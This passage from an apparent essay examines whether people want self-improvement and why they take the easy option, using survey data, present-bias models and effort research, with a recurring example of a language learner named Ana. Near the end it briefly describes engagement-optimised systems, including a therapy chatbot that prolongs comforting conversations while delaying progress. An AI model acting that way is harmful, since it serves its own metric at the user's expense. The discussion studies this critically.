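| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder or more meaningful work |
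| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, wellbeing, health, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate and inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and expanding a business |
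| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Gaining knowledge and skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music, films or books |

About a fifth of people wanted to improve themselves, if we combine the categories "personal transformation" and "learning and growth". About a third wanted what Anthropic calls "room for life", meaning more time, money or mental energy. Even a fifth is a generous estimate, because 21 per cent of the people in the personal transformation category wanted support with their mental health, 8 per cent wanted help with their physical health, and 5 per cent wanted a romantic connection with an AI. Someone who wants to stop having panic attacks wants something important, but it may be relief rather than development.

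These figures show only what people wanted most, so they are less damaging to the premise than they look. Someone who would love to learn the piano but is behind with the rent would probably be counted under financial independence. Some of those who wanted professional excellence must also have hoped to get better at their jobs. When Anthropic counted everyone who discussed learning as a benefit of AI at any point in the interview, the share rose to 33 per cent, and nine in ten of those people had already seen the benefit. This share doesn't measure how many people want to learn either, since people can notice that AI has taught them something without having set out to learn it.

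Asking about a magic wand probably lowers the figure for learning too, because a wand produces results at once and people who like working things out for themselves have little reason to wish for that. What people ask for also depends on what they lack. Learning was the main wish of 14 per cent of people in Central Asia and 13 per cent in South Asia, where many mentioned a shortage of teachers or the cost of education. The share may be low elsewhere partly because people already have good teachers.

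Many people first mentioned productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they talked about life outside work. People who had wanted AI to deal with their email turned out to want more time with their families. A freelancer in Japan wanted to use less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more books. Most of these answers moved from work towards family and leisure, not towards learning. But the freelancer wanted less effort at work partly to make room for reading, and an assistant that took over the client work would serve both wishes.

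The follow-up questions may also have steered people. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, an interview one participant posted online, the person wants help with research, planning and the small tasks that pile up around side projects. The interviewer then asks what handing all this to AI would free them for. Because that question presupposes that people want help in order to do something else, they are likely to name something else.

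### Fear of losing the ability to think

In the same interviews, 17 per cent of people worried that relying on AI would make people lose skills or leave them unable to think for themselves. Almost half of those who worried had seen this happen. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts wondered whether they were losing the ability to read one unaided.

Anthropic (2026) found much more of this worry in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, a survey of 51,993 Americans that included people who do not use AI. In that survey, 56 per cent were at least somewhat worried. Respondents chose from a list of twenty possible harms, whereas the Claude users had to think of the harm themselves, which probably explains much of the gap. The Americans who used AI least were the most worried. The figure was 62 per cent among those who never used it at work and 46 per cent among those who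 used it there every day.

This fear shows only that people want to stay capable, though defenders of the reply might take it as evidence that people want to grow. A person can dread losing their skills without wanting new ones. An AI that respected the fear would leave people enough practice to keep their skills, but they could still stagnate.

The interviews have other limits. Everyone interviewed was an active user who found Claude worth using and agreed to talk about it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before asking about developments that would conflict with them, and Anthropic accepts that this may have led people to dwell on the positive.

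An AI also sorted the answers, though people might not have done it much more consistently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) labelled the values in 1,500 short statements about how AI should behave. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two human readers reached 0.49, and a human and a language model reached 0.55. If "personal transformation" and "learning and growth" are as hard to tell apart, the decimals in Anthropic's figures mean little, though the broad pattern probably holds.

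### The wish to change one's own personality

Psychologists have come closer to the premise by asking people whether they want to change their personalities. They usually divide personality into five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience, which includes intellectual curiosity. The most cited study is Hudson and Roberts's *Goals to change personality traits* (2014). According to the textbook chapter *Personality Change*, between 87 and 97 per cent of their respondents wanted to change, depending on the trait. Hudson et al. (2018) give a range of 85 to 95 per cent across several studies, and report that the wish is only slightly more common among younger people.

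Other ways of asking give lower figures. For *Who in the World is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* (2021), Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues asked 13,278 college students in 56 countries whether they were currently trying to change some aspect of their personality, and about 60 per cent said yes. The share ranged from 21 per cent in Kenya to 82 per cent in Thailand, and was about 48 per cent in the United States.

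In the master's thesis *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire*, Ackerman (2025) asked the same 1,102 American students several versions of the question.

| What students agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| I want to change my personality | 37% |
| I have a goal to change my personality | 29% |
| I want to change on a particular trait | 39% (agreeableness) to 57% (extraversion) |
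| I want to change on at least one of the five traits | 90% |
| I have a goal to change on at least one of the five traits | 76% |

One could therefore use the same students to argue that nearly everybody wants to change or that most people don't. Ackerman observes that people agree more often as the questions become more specific, and that Hudson and Roberts, who got some of the highest figures, asked the most specific questions. Part of the rise occurs because a person asked about five traits has five chances to say yes. But a specific question can also bring to mind a real wish that a general one misses, since someone who doesn't want to be a different person may still want to stop putting things off.

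The specific questions are the fairer test of the premise, which requires only that most people have some aspiration. Almost all the students had one, as only 4 per cent rejected change on all five traits. However, both studies were of students, who are at an age when people expect to change.

Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, studied older and more varied groups, one of 2,792 German-speaking adults and one of 6,787 English-speaking adults. They asked about 24 "character strengths", such as kindness, perseverance and love of learning. On average, people in both groups wanted more of every strength, and age made little difference.

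### What people want to change

Wanting to change one's personality differs from wanting to learn. When Baranski and colleagues asked the students what they were trying to change, 30 per cent of those who answered wanted more emotional stability and 20 per cent wanted more conscientiousness. The students wrote about shyness, procrastination, anxiety and holding grudges.

Few people put curiosity first when they have to choose what to improve. Gander and Wagner let 1,018 of the German-speaking adults pick one strength to train for eight weeks. Sixteen per cent chose self-regulation and 14 per cent chose zest, but only 1 per cent chose love of learning. If people had chosen at random, each strength would have got about 4 per cent. Each person could choose only from the five strengths they most wanted to increase, so anyone who wanted more love of learning but wanted five other strengths more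 could not choose it. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* (2024) reports that, of 874 people in a programme for changing one's personality, 63 wanted to become more open to experience, while 257 wanted more emotional stability.

The findings suggest that when people think about improving themselves, they think first of becoming calmer, livelier and better organised. Those aspirations about character count as growth, but they give less support to the hope that people will keep developing their abilities and ideas. The findings don't show that few people want to learn. Wanting to love learning more is a second-order desire, and Ana can want to speak Portuguese without it. People who already love learning don't need to train the trait.

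People's reasons for wanting to change pose a bigger problem for the reply. Among Ackerman's students who wanted to change their personality, 80 per cent wanted more confidence, 75 per cent more self-esteem and 72 per cent more happiness. Gander and Wagner found that people were keener to increase the strengths that go with wellbeing, and that a strength's moral value did not predict how much they wanted it. For many people, then, growth seems to be partly a way to feel better. If an AI could make them feel better more easily, it would satisfy much of their motive for growing, and they might not mind having stayed the same.

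### Whether people say what sounds admirable

Few people like to tell a researcher that they don't want to improve. Baranski and colleagues warn that rating scales may lead people to endorse several admirable changes without working towards each of them. This is one reason they asked students to describe the changes in their own words. Anthropic's interviewer may also have encouraged admirable answers. In *what the ai*, another interview that a user posted, it introduces the magic-wand question as "something more aspirational".

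Lists can have a similar effect. In a pilot study, Ackerman had students write down their reasons for wanting to change, and few mentioned low self-esteem or unhappiness. When other students ticked reasons on a list, both were among the most popular. The list may have reminded them of reasons they really had, or suggested reasons they would not otherwise have given.

Still, people who were mainly trying to look good would probably have answered differently. An entrepreneur in Honduras told Anthropic's interviewer about relaxing while AI did the work and built the wealth. Gander and Wagner's respondents wanted kindness, honesty and fairness less than most other strengths, although these are among the most admirable. They may have thought they had enough already, or been embarrassed to admit that they needed more honesty. Of the 8,204 students who told Baranski and colleagues that they were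 trying to change, only 170 left blank the next question, which asked what they were changing. Most of these students therefore had at least one fault in mind, though naming it doesn't prove that they were working on it.

Respondents' wish for approval probably inflates the figures near 90 per cent more than it inflates the 60 per cent figure for people who said they were trying to change. Even if one discounts the higher figures heavily, most people probably have some aspiration to improve themselves.

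### Having grown, growing and being challenged

"I want to grow" can express at least three desires, which most surveys do not separate. Ana may want the result, which is being able to speak Portuguese. She may want the process of learning it, including the evenings of looking up verbs and getting them wrong. Or she may want someone else to challenge her, for example by sending back her clumsy message and telling her to try again.

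A person can have any of these desires without the others. If Ana would happily take a pill that made her fluent overnight, she wants only the result. Someone who does crosswords every morning may enjoy the struggle and not care about getting better. A runner may hire a strict coach because she dislikes training.

The evidence mainly supports the claim that people want to have grown. Gander and Wagner asked people whether they wanted more of a strength than they had, and Ackerman asked students whether they wanted to change, but neither question was about how the change should happen. Someone who wants to be less anxious can say yes to either while hoping the change will take no work.

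There is less evidence that people want the process of improving than that they want the result. The students who said they were trying to change were at least willing to go through the process, but that doesn't show they valued it, since people also put up with dental treatment to have good teeth. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed did seem to value the activity itself. An entrepreneur living in a war zone in Ukraine said that the best way to cope with nights of shelling was to become immersed in learning something. A person in Germany complained that AI was painting and writing poetry while people emptied the dishwasher, when it should be the other way round. This is a wish for time to paint rather than for finished paintings. Nobody has counted how many people feel this way, and in the research that Zohar and colleagues cite, people who rated effortful lives as better still said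 that they preferred ease.

Evidence that people want others to challenge them is weaker still. About 11 per cent of the people Anthropic interviewed worried that AI was too agreeable. One American said that Claude had encouraged a mistaken view of problems in their family and should have been more critical. Another thought that people need some friction in their relationships to grow.

The statements that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed give some idea of how people would receive a challenging assistant. Of the 1,500 respondents, 22 per cent asked for politeness and 18 per cent did not want AI to influence their opinions, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Some wanted the truth even if it hurt. People who want politeness or no influence on their opinions need not object to a good teacher, since an assistant can correct Ana's verbs politely without influencing her opinions.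 They might well object if it questioned her decision to give up the language. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no category for wanting to be challenged, so that wish could easily have gone uncounted.

Critics usually reply that the first premise claims too much. Most people probably want to have improved in some respect. Defenders have much less reason to say that most people want the difficulty of improving, and hardly any to say that most want an AI to supply it. They could instead claim only that most people want the result, but someone who wants only the result has no objection to an assistant that removes all the effort, as long as they still get the result.

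### People who do not want to improve themselves

Ackerman's findings suggest that people who do not want to change are mostly content with themselves rather than lazy or in denial. In answer to the general question, 46 per cent of the students did not want to change their personality. Of these, 82 per cent were content with themselves even if they weren't perfect, and 73 per cent said their personality had got them where they were. Only 12 per cent thought changing would be too difficult, and 13 per cent thought it was impossible. Students who were less interested in changing tended to have higher self-esteem and to be more satisfied with their lives.

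Friends, relatives and others who knew some of the students mostly agreed with them. Ackerman heard from 610 of these people, and about 80 per cent rejected the idea that the student should change in general. The students had chosen them, so their answers were probably somewhat generous. But someone who is doing well and whose friends like them as they are has a fair reason not to change their personality, and may still want to learn a new skill, such as playing the cello.

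Others already have as much challenge as they can manage. One American healthcare professional told Anthropic's interviewer about caring for dying parents while doing a demanding job where decisions deeply affect other people's lives. This person wanted relief, and an assistant that turned each request into an exercise would make their life harder.

If people are content and have no wish to grow, an AI can satisfy their preferences without helping them grow. Critics who think such people are missing something would have to appeal to an objective list of what is good for them.

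## Why the wish to grow often loses at the moment of choice

Most people want to improve in some respect, but many take the easy option when they have to choose. Ana is sincere when she tells her friends she wants to become fluent, yet she has asked for a finished message every evening. If people nearly always act on momentary wants over their aspirations, an assistant that follows their requests will seldom help them grow. Economists mostly explain such lapses by the timing of drawbacks and benefits, and psychologists by how unpleasant it is to think hard.

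### How present bias reverses a plan

Present bias, which may explain why the professor's students hand their coursework to AI, can lead people to reverse their plans when the time comes. Economists usually model this with the quasi-hyperbolic formula, in which a person choosing today values an option at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is the value of the option's effects today, u₁ is the value of its effects tomorrow, and so on, with bad effects counted as negative. The factor δ is an ordinary discount for waiting and is close to 1 for a single day. The factor β, between 0 and 1, represents present bias. It shrinks every future value by the same proportion and leaves today's unchanged. A person whose β is 1 has no present bias.

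Suppose that an evening of practice costs Ana 10 in tiresome effort and brings her 16 later, when she can talk to her friends. A finished message costs her nothing and teaches her nothing. Her β is 0.5, and δ is 1 to keep the sums simple. On Monday she thinks about practising on Tuesday. The effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so she halves both:

0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3.

The result is above zero, so she plans to practise. By Tuesday evening the effort is immediate and she feels all of it, while the benefit is still to come:

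0.5 × 16 − 10 = −2.

She asks for the finished message. She hasn't changed her mind about Portuguese or discovered that practice is harder than she thought. If she now thinks about Wednesday, she gets 3 again and makes the same plan.

Ana will practise tonight only if 16β is greater than 10, so β must be above 0.625. She would practise with a β of 0.7 but not with 0.6. But she would plan to practise tomorrow at any positive β, so we can't tell from her plans how strong her present bias is.

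Ordinary impatience doesn't reverse plans in this way. Someone with no present bias who cared little about the distant future might count the 16 as only 8. She would decline to practise on Tuesday, but she wouldn't have planned to practise in the first place.

Present bias doesn't defeat every aspiration, either. With a β of 0.5 and a benefit of 16, Ana practises whenever the effort is below 8, and she doesn't plan to practise if it is above 16. She makes plans and breaks them only when the effort is between 8 and 16.

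### People who foresee the reversal and people who don't

Economists call people with present bias sophisticated if they know they will reverse their plans, and naive if they don't. Ana can be naive even if she knows her self-control is imperfect. Her β is 0.5, and if she believes it is above 0.625, she will wrongly expect to practise tomorrow. She then treats each finished message as an exception, and after a month she has made thirty.

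A sophisticated Ana expects to give in. Expecting this doesn't make practice less tiresome on Tuesday evening, but it gives her a reason to look for a commitment device, an arrangement that limits or penalises her own later choices. A naive Ana sees no need for one because she doesn't expect to give in.

Gym memberships let researchers compare what people expect of themselves with what they do. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied three years of attendance records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members could buy a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit or pay a flat monthly fee. In their first six months, the 866 members who chose the monthly contract and personally paid over $70 a month averaged 4.4 visits a month, at about $17 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money with the pass.

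People who foresaw their own delays might have chosen the flat fee deliberately, because it makes each extra visit free and so removes one excuse for staying at home. They would also have had good reason to cancel soon after they stopped going. But members who cancelled let an average of 2.3 full months pass after their last visit, and spent $187 on fees in that time. The researchers also interviewed 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall, who expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members in the clubs' records went 4.2 times.

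This points towards naivety, though not conclusively. The people surveyed in the mall were not the gym members in the records. Members may also have misjudged their future free time rather than their self-control, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of their findings. Members still went about once a week, so their wish to exercise didn't always lose, though it seems to have lost more often than they expected.

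### Choosing for now and choosing for later

If present bias explains such lapses, the same people should choose more virtuously for next week than for tonight. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) looks at series of choices between "vices", which bring a small reward now and a large loss later, and "virtues", which bring a small loss now and a large reward later. Crooked Timber's *More on Netflix* (2004) describes an experiment of this kind with films, in which people who chose all their films at once picked many more virtues than people who chose one at a time, who picked mostly vices.

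Present bias would produce this result, because someone who chooses several films at once is choosing mostly for later. But people who choose several things together also tend to want variety, and might include a highbrow film for that reason alone.

Rental records avoid that problem, because customers order films to watch later and then choose among them when they want to watch something. Milkman (2009), in *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications*, used the records of an online DVD rental company and found that people put off watching the films they think they should watch. These customers had wanted the highbrow films enough to order them. Not every delay need be a lapse, since some customers may have been sensibly waiting until they were alert enough to enjoy the film.

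Watching a serious film takes only mild effort, but practising a language is more like work. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, tested mental effort directly. They offered psychology students a choice between $20 for typing words backwards and a smaller payment for doing nothing, then adjusted the smaller payment until the students had no clear preference. That amount shows how much the $20 was worth to them after taking the effort of typing into account. In each choice, the typing and the payment were scheduled for the same time, either now, in a day or in a month.

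| Words to type backwards | Value of $20 now | In a day | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $15.39 | $15.86 | $16.04 |
| 50 | $11.19 | $13.15 | $13.03 |
| 75 | $9.97 | $11.44 | $11.94 |
| 100 | $7.63 | $9.04 | $10.17 |

Effort put students off more when it was immediate. Most of the difference was between effort now and effort tomorrow, and the further difference between a day's delay and a month's was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the quasi-hyperbolic formula, in which β separates the present from all future times.

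The figures also give a rough estimate of β if we assume that the students thought of the payment, a shopping voucher, as something to spend later, so that only the typing was immediate. Typing 100 words reduced the value of the reward by $12.37 now and by $9.83 in a month. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a β of about 0.8. With that β, Ana would practise, since 0.8 × 16 − 10 = 2.8. Present bias of this strength would keep someone from acting on an aspiration only if the immediate effort outweighed four-fifths of the later benefit.

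The estimate is weak evidence. Johnson and Most always asked about the delays in the same order, and they discarded the data from 29 of their 101 students. The task was typing backwards, which nobody aspires to do, so the experiment could not show how far reluctance keeps people from acting on an aspiration. Still, the estimate suggests that Ana's β of 0.5 may be unusually low.

### How unpleasant it is to think hard

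Present bias keeps Ana from practising only because practice is a burden at the time. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) asked whether mental effort generally feels bad. They combined 170 studies of 4,670 people doing 358 tasks, including flying simulators and working in virtual reality. All the studies used a questionnaire on which people rate how hard they worked and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

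Tasks that took more effort produced much more of these feelings. The link was about as strong for people with and without a university education, for tasks with and without feedback, and whether or not people controlled how they did the task. It was weaker but still clear in studies from Asia. David and colleagues suggest this may be because many students there spend long hours studying, but they allow that the translated questions may have had different connotations.

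David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call this conclusion premature. They argue that the question about effort really measures how difficult a task is, and that people may dislike difficulty without disliking thought. They also doubt that the tasks included thinking that people had started on their own initiative, which theories of motivation predict feels better. David and colleagues had already acknowledged that most of the tasks came with instructions and some external reward, but they found no sign that more freedom made effort more pleasant.

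Other research gives the critics some support. An abstract in Information for Practice (2025) describes two studies in which people thought of the effort a task demands quite differently from the effort they choose to invest. The researchers suggest that how unpleasant effort is may depend on whether it is demanded or chosen. If so, Ana might mind the same verb exercise less if she had decided to do it than if she had asked her assistant for help and been set the exercise instead.

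### Why people also seek effort out

Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that people avoid effort but also value it, and sometimes choose an activity because it is hard. Millions of people play chess, others run ultramarathons, and mountaineers would rather climb to a summit than be given a lift.

David and colleagues think people play chess despite the effort because the pleasure of winning or improving outweighs the strain. In their view, players enjoy the game but not the strain itself. In a later chapter, *Effort paradox redux* (2025), Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders take this possibility seriously, suggesting that people may mistake their pleasure in a result for pleasure in the effort, or may seek effort only for its rewards. Their third explanation is that valuing effort as well as disliking it stops people from doing too little or too much.

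The disagreement matters for the reply that people want to grow. If chess players want the effort as well as the rewards, an AI that honoured all their preferences would have to leave some of the effort to them.

When effort adds value, it often does so too late to affect the choice. Inzlicht and colleagues list twelve theories and phenomena in which effort increases value, and in seven of them the increase comes only after the effort. People like furniture more once they have built it themselves, for example, and are more careful with money they had to earn. Ana might be prouder of a clumsy message she wrote herself than of a polished one from her assistant. But she would feel that pride only after writing the message, so it can affect her choice only if she expects it.

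Learned industriousness is one exception. If effort regularly brings rewards, people and animals can come to find effort itself less unpleasant, or even rewarding. David and colleagues describe an early experiment in which rats that had to run back and forth five times for a reward later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to run only once. Each group had only five rats, but David and colleagues report that more recent studies of people support the principle. They also point out that the classic research measured how hard animals worked, not how they felt, so it doesn't show that effort became pleasant.

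Boredom can also make people choose effort. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) let students choose repeatedly between two of three options: adding 3 to each of four digits, adding 1 to each, or doing nothing for ten seconds. Students chose the harder sums more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the easier sums. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that people preferred hard sums to doing nothing but were indifferent between doing nothing and easy sums. Embrey and colleagues did not reproduce that odd pattern, but they agree that people will work to escape boredom.

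Some people choose effort over easier options. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* reports a number-sorting experiment in which a quarter of participants kept choosing effort even when it earned them nothing extra. Some said the sorting was interesting, while others disliked waiting idly or did not want to lose practice. The researchers concede that the task may have been too easy to put anyone off.

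Neuroscience News reports a more optimistic theory, that people avoid wasting effort rather than effort itself. Its supporters point out that ten-month-old babies try harder after watching an adult persevere, and that children of about six smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one. If they are right, Ana's reluctance depends partly on whether she thinks the practice is working.

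### Learning more and feeling it less

Learners often can't tell whether practice is helping them. The best-known evidence is *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), which found that students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less. The study randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups got the same content and handouts, and the instructors did not promote either method, so better material or persuasion is unlikely to explain the difference in how much students felt they had learned.

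The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* describes later interviews in which students complained that the active classes felt disjointed. They disliked switching between group work and the instructor's feedback, and they worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. These complaints are reasonable, but students who chose a class by how it felt would have picked the one that taught them less. One scientist quoted in *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019) suggests that student evaluations may be a poor guide to learning for the same reason.

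Misjudging the benefit of effort, unlike present bias, can stop a person from even planning to make the effort. Suppose Ana takes her struggle with the verbs as a sign that she is getting nowhere, and expects a benefit of 8 from an evening's practice when the real benefit would be 16. She now values practising tomorrow at 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1, so she no longer intends to do it. If asked on a free afternoon, she would sincerely say that practising wasn't worth it.

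TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* advises teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. This might correct Ana's estimate and restore her plan for Tuesday, but it would not get her to follow the plan on Tuesday evening, when the sum would still come to −2.

### When momentary wants win

People often choose momentary wants over their aspirations, but not always. A news item on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website reports his finding that people succeed in resisting temptation about half the time when they report deliberately using willpower, and about a third of the time when they don't.

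The wish to grow seems most likely to lose when the effort is immediate and nearly outweighs the benefit the person expects, and when something easier and more enjoyable is within reach. The experiment by Embrey and colleagues illustrates the effect of surroundings. The odds that students chose the harder option were about two and a half times as high in the laboratory as online. In the laboratory, they sat alone with only a computer, and the researchers had taken their phones. The two groups took part at different times and without random assignment, so the phones may not explain all of the difference.

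Other people's behaviour can also affect the choice. Lewis (2026), in *Inside the Mind*, reproduces the abstract of twelve studies by Zohar and Inzlicht with a total of 1,957 participants. People worked harder when they believed that others worked hard, but did not work less when they believed that others made little effort. Ana might find it easier to practise in an evening class, where she would see classmates struggling with the same verbs, than alone with an assistant.

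Some people are also more likely than others to act on their aspirations. Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking "need for cognition". In Johnson and Most's experiment, the third of students who scored highest on it gave up less of the reward's value to avoid typing, and it made no difference to them whether the typing was immediate. Students in the lowest third were more reluctant the sooner they had to start. Each group had only 24 students, but *Cognitive effort investment* cites earlier research with similar results, including a study in which people with more self-control were less inclined to avoid demanding tasks.

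Ability matters as well as temperament. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports experiments in which people strongly preferred an easy task overall, but some sometimes chose a harder one, especially for a larger reward. The amount the harder task slowed a person down helped predict whether they would choose it. This is a problem for a beginner like Ana, who needs practice more than a fluent speaker does but has to put more effort into each sentence.

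### An easy option that costs almost nothing

An assistant need not change Ana's desires to change what she does. In the sums above, practice costs 10 more than its alternative because a finished message costs nothing. Before she had an assistant, she could have asked a bilingual colleague to write the message, which meant waiting for an answer and owing a favour. Suppose this cost her 4. Practice was then only 6 worse than the easy option, and

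0.5 × 16 − 6 = 2,

so she wrote the message herself. In general she practises if the easy option costs her more than 2. The assistant has brought that cost down to almost nothing, and she stops practising even though she wants to be fluent as much as before and her present bias is no stronger.

People could always avoid some effort by asking for help, but help was often slow, expensive or embarrassing to ask for. These small obstacles kept many people working toward goals they would otherwise have given up. When AI removes the obstacles, the people who only narrowly chose to make the effort will lose the most.

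*The extended hollowed mind* similarly argues that AI answers are good, instant and effortless, so students will tend to take them even when they know that this undermines their long-term goals. It predicts that people with a low need for cognition will be the most vulnerable. This argument is theoretical, but the studies of effort give it some support.

An assistant can also hide what Ana is missing. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* warns that people may mistake a fluent AI answer for their own understanding. If Ana believes she picks up 10 of the 16 just by reading her finished messages, practice seems to add only 6. Her plan for tomorrow is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. With present bias alone, she would still intend to practise tomorrow, but because of this mistake she no longer does, and she may think her Portuguese is improving well.

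The same assistant could make practice easier by finding the right verb table for Ana and correcting her draft at once. If that reduced the effort of an evening's practice from 10 to 7, the sum would become 0.5 × 16 − 7 = 1, and she would practise even though she could still get a finished message with no effort. This assumes that the easier practice teaches her as much, which trials of AI tutors have to establish, and that being helped doesn't change how willing she is to persist. The assistant could safely find the verb table, but if it also chose the verb for her, she would benefit less from the practice as well as putting in less effort.

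## How an assistant works out which want to serve

Even if Ana's wish to be fluent should prevail on some evenings, an assistant can act on that wish only if it can tell that she has it and that tonight's request conflicts with it. The assistant has to infer both from what she says and does, and most of what she does suggests that she wants finished messages.

### The evidence an assistant has

Developers learn what users want mainly from their choices, the time they spend, the ratings they give and the goals they state. Ana chooses a finished message every evening, keeps coming back, and rates the messages highly because they are good. The only evidence that she wants something else is her remark, months ago, that she wanted to become fluent. A system that just adds up the evidence will give one remark little weight against hundreds of requests.

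To learn from choices, a system also needs a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the most common theory in AI assumes that people usually pick what they value most but sometimes make random mistakes. When there are two options, the theory gives

odds of choosing A over B = e^(k(A − B)).

Here A and B are the values of the options, and k is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose Ana had practised on three evenings out of thirty, so that the odds of her choosing a finished message were 9 to 1. With k set to 1, the system would infer that a message is worth about 2.2 more to her than an evening's practice. A different k would change the size of the gap, but the system would still infer that she values the message more.

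More evenings of data would average out Ana's random mistakes but not her present bias, which pushes her towards the finished message every time. The system would only become more confident in the wrong answer.

### When time spent tracks benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people could regret the time they spend online even without companies' pursuit of profit, which critics often blame. They imagine a platform run only to benefit its users, whose operators can see only how long people stay. The operators are like a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

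In their model, a user looks at items such as posts or videos, one after another. The user has an impulsive part and a reflective part. The reflective part decides whether to visit the platform. After each item the impulsive part reacts first, and with probability p it wants another, so the user carries on without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to continue.

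The reflective part gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. The expected benefit of a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wants on reflection, and the second covers the items the user then views only on impulse. Those extra items lengthen the visit but reduce its benefit.

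Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. The results then depend on p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Items the user didn't want | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 24 items and leave the user 9 worse off, so the reflective part stays away. If a platform kept making its content more moreish, visits would grow longer until the user suddenly quit.

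When p is zero, the benefit is (v − W) times the number of items. If the platform improves its content so that the user wants nine items instead of five, the benefit rises from 10 to 18. Raising the moreishness to 0.8 also produces visits of nine items, but the benefit is only 6. The platform therefore cannot tell from the length of visits whether it has helped the user.

Time spent can mislead even when users aren't impulsive, if longer content is worth less per item. Someone might watch a long series of instructional videos because the platform did not offer the short one that would have been enough. Moreish content isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what grabs them. If the average value of an item rises along with its moreishness, some increase in both can leave the user better off.

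In the model, the reflective part correctly predicts how much a visit will be worth, but the gym members who paid for visits they didn't make suggest that many people predict this badly. A user who underestimated p would keep visiting at a loss, so even the decision to come back would not show that the visits did any good. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the reflective part's preferences are the user's real ones, which Frankfurt's critics dispute.

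Which want an AI assistant serves depends largely on what its developers measure. Ana might spend two minutes getting a finished message, or half an hour being coached to write one. An assistant built to maximise the time users spend with it would coach her, though it might also drag the lesson out. An assistant built to maximise completed requests would write her messages.

### Users who teach the system what they want

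Ana could try to teach the assistant to offer coaching by refusing finished messages until it does. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort for a user.

Shirali also splits the user in two, but here the reflective part decides whether to accept each thing the system offers, and the impulsive part decides how long to stay with it. The system offers either a tempting option or one that holds people for less time. Some users benefit more from the tempting option and others from the alternative. The system tries to maximise engagement, and it infers each user's type from what they accept and refuse.

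If enough users are like Ana, the system will readily adapt to them. The difficulty arises when most users are happy with the tempting option, so the system offers it by default. Ana then has to turn down something of value now to get something better later.

Suppose a finished message is worth 9 to her each evening, and coached practice is worth 10 after subtracting the effort. She multiplies the value of each further evening by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. Accepting finished messages from now on is worth

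9/(1 − γ).

In the difficult case the other users never refuse, so a single refusal shows the system what she prefers. Refusing brings her nothing tonight and 10 on every later evening, which is worth

10γ/(1 − γ).

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many evenings Ana takes into account. The horizon must be longer than the value of the better option divided by the difference between the two options' values, which here means more than 10. If a finished message were worth only 5 to Ana, a horizon of just over 2 would be enough. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the alternative, because each refusal gives up a lot and gains little.

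Users who look far enough ahead can steer the system towards what benefits them. Other users accept whatever it offers, and it keeps offering what scores well on its own measure of success. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations with comforting replies while delaying progress. To get more useful replies, a patient would have to break off conversations that feel good.

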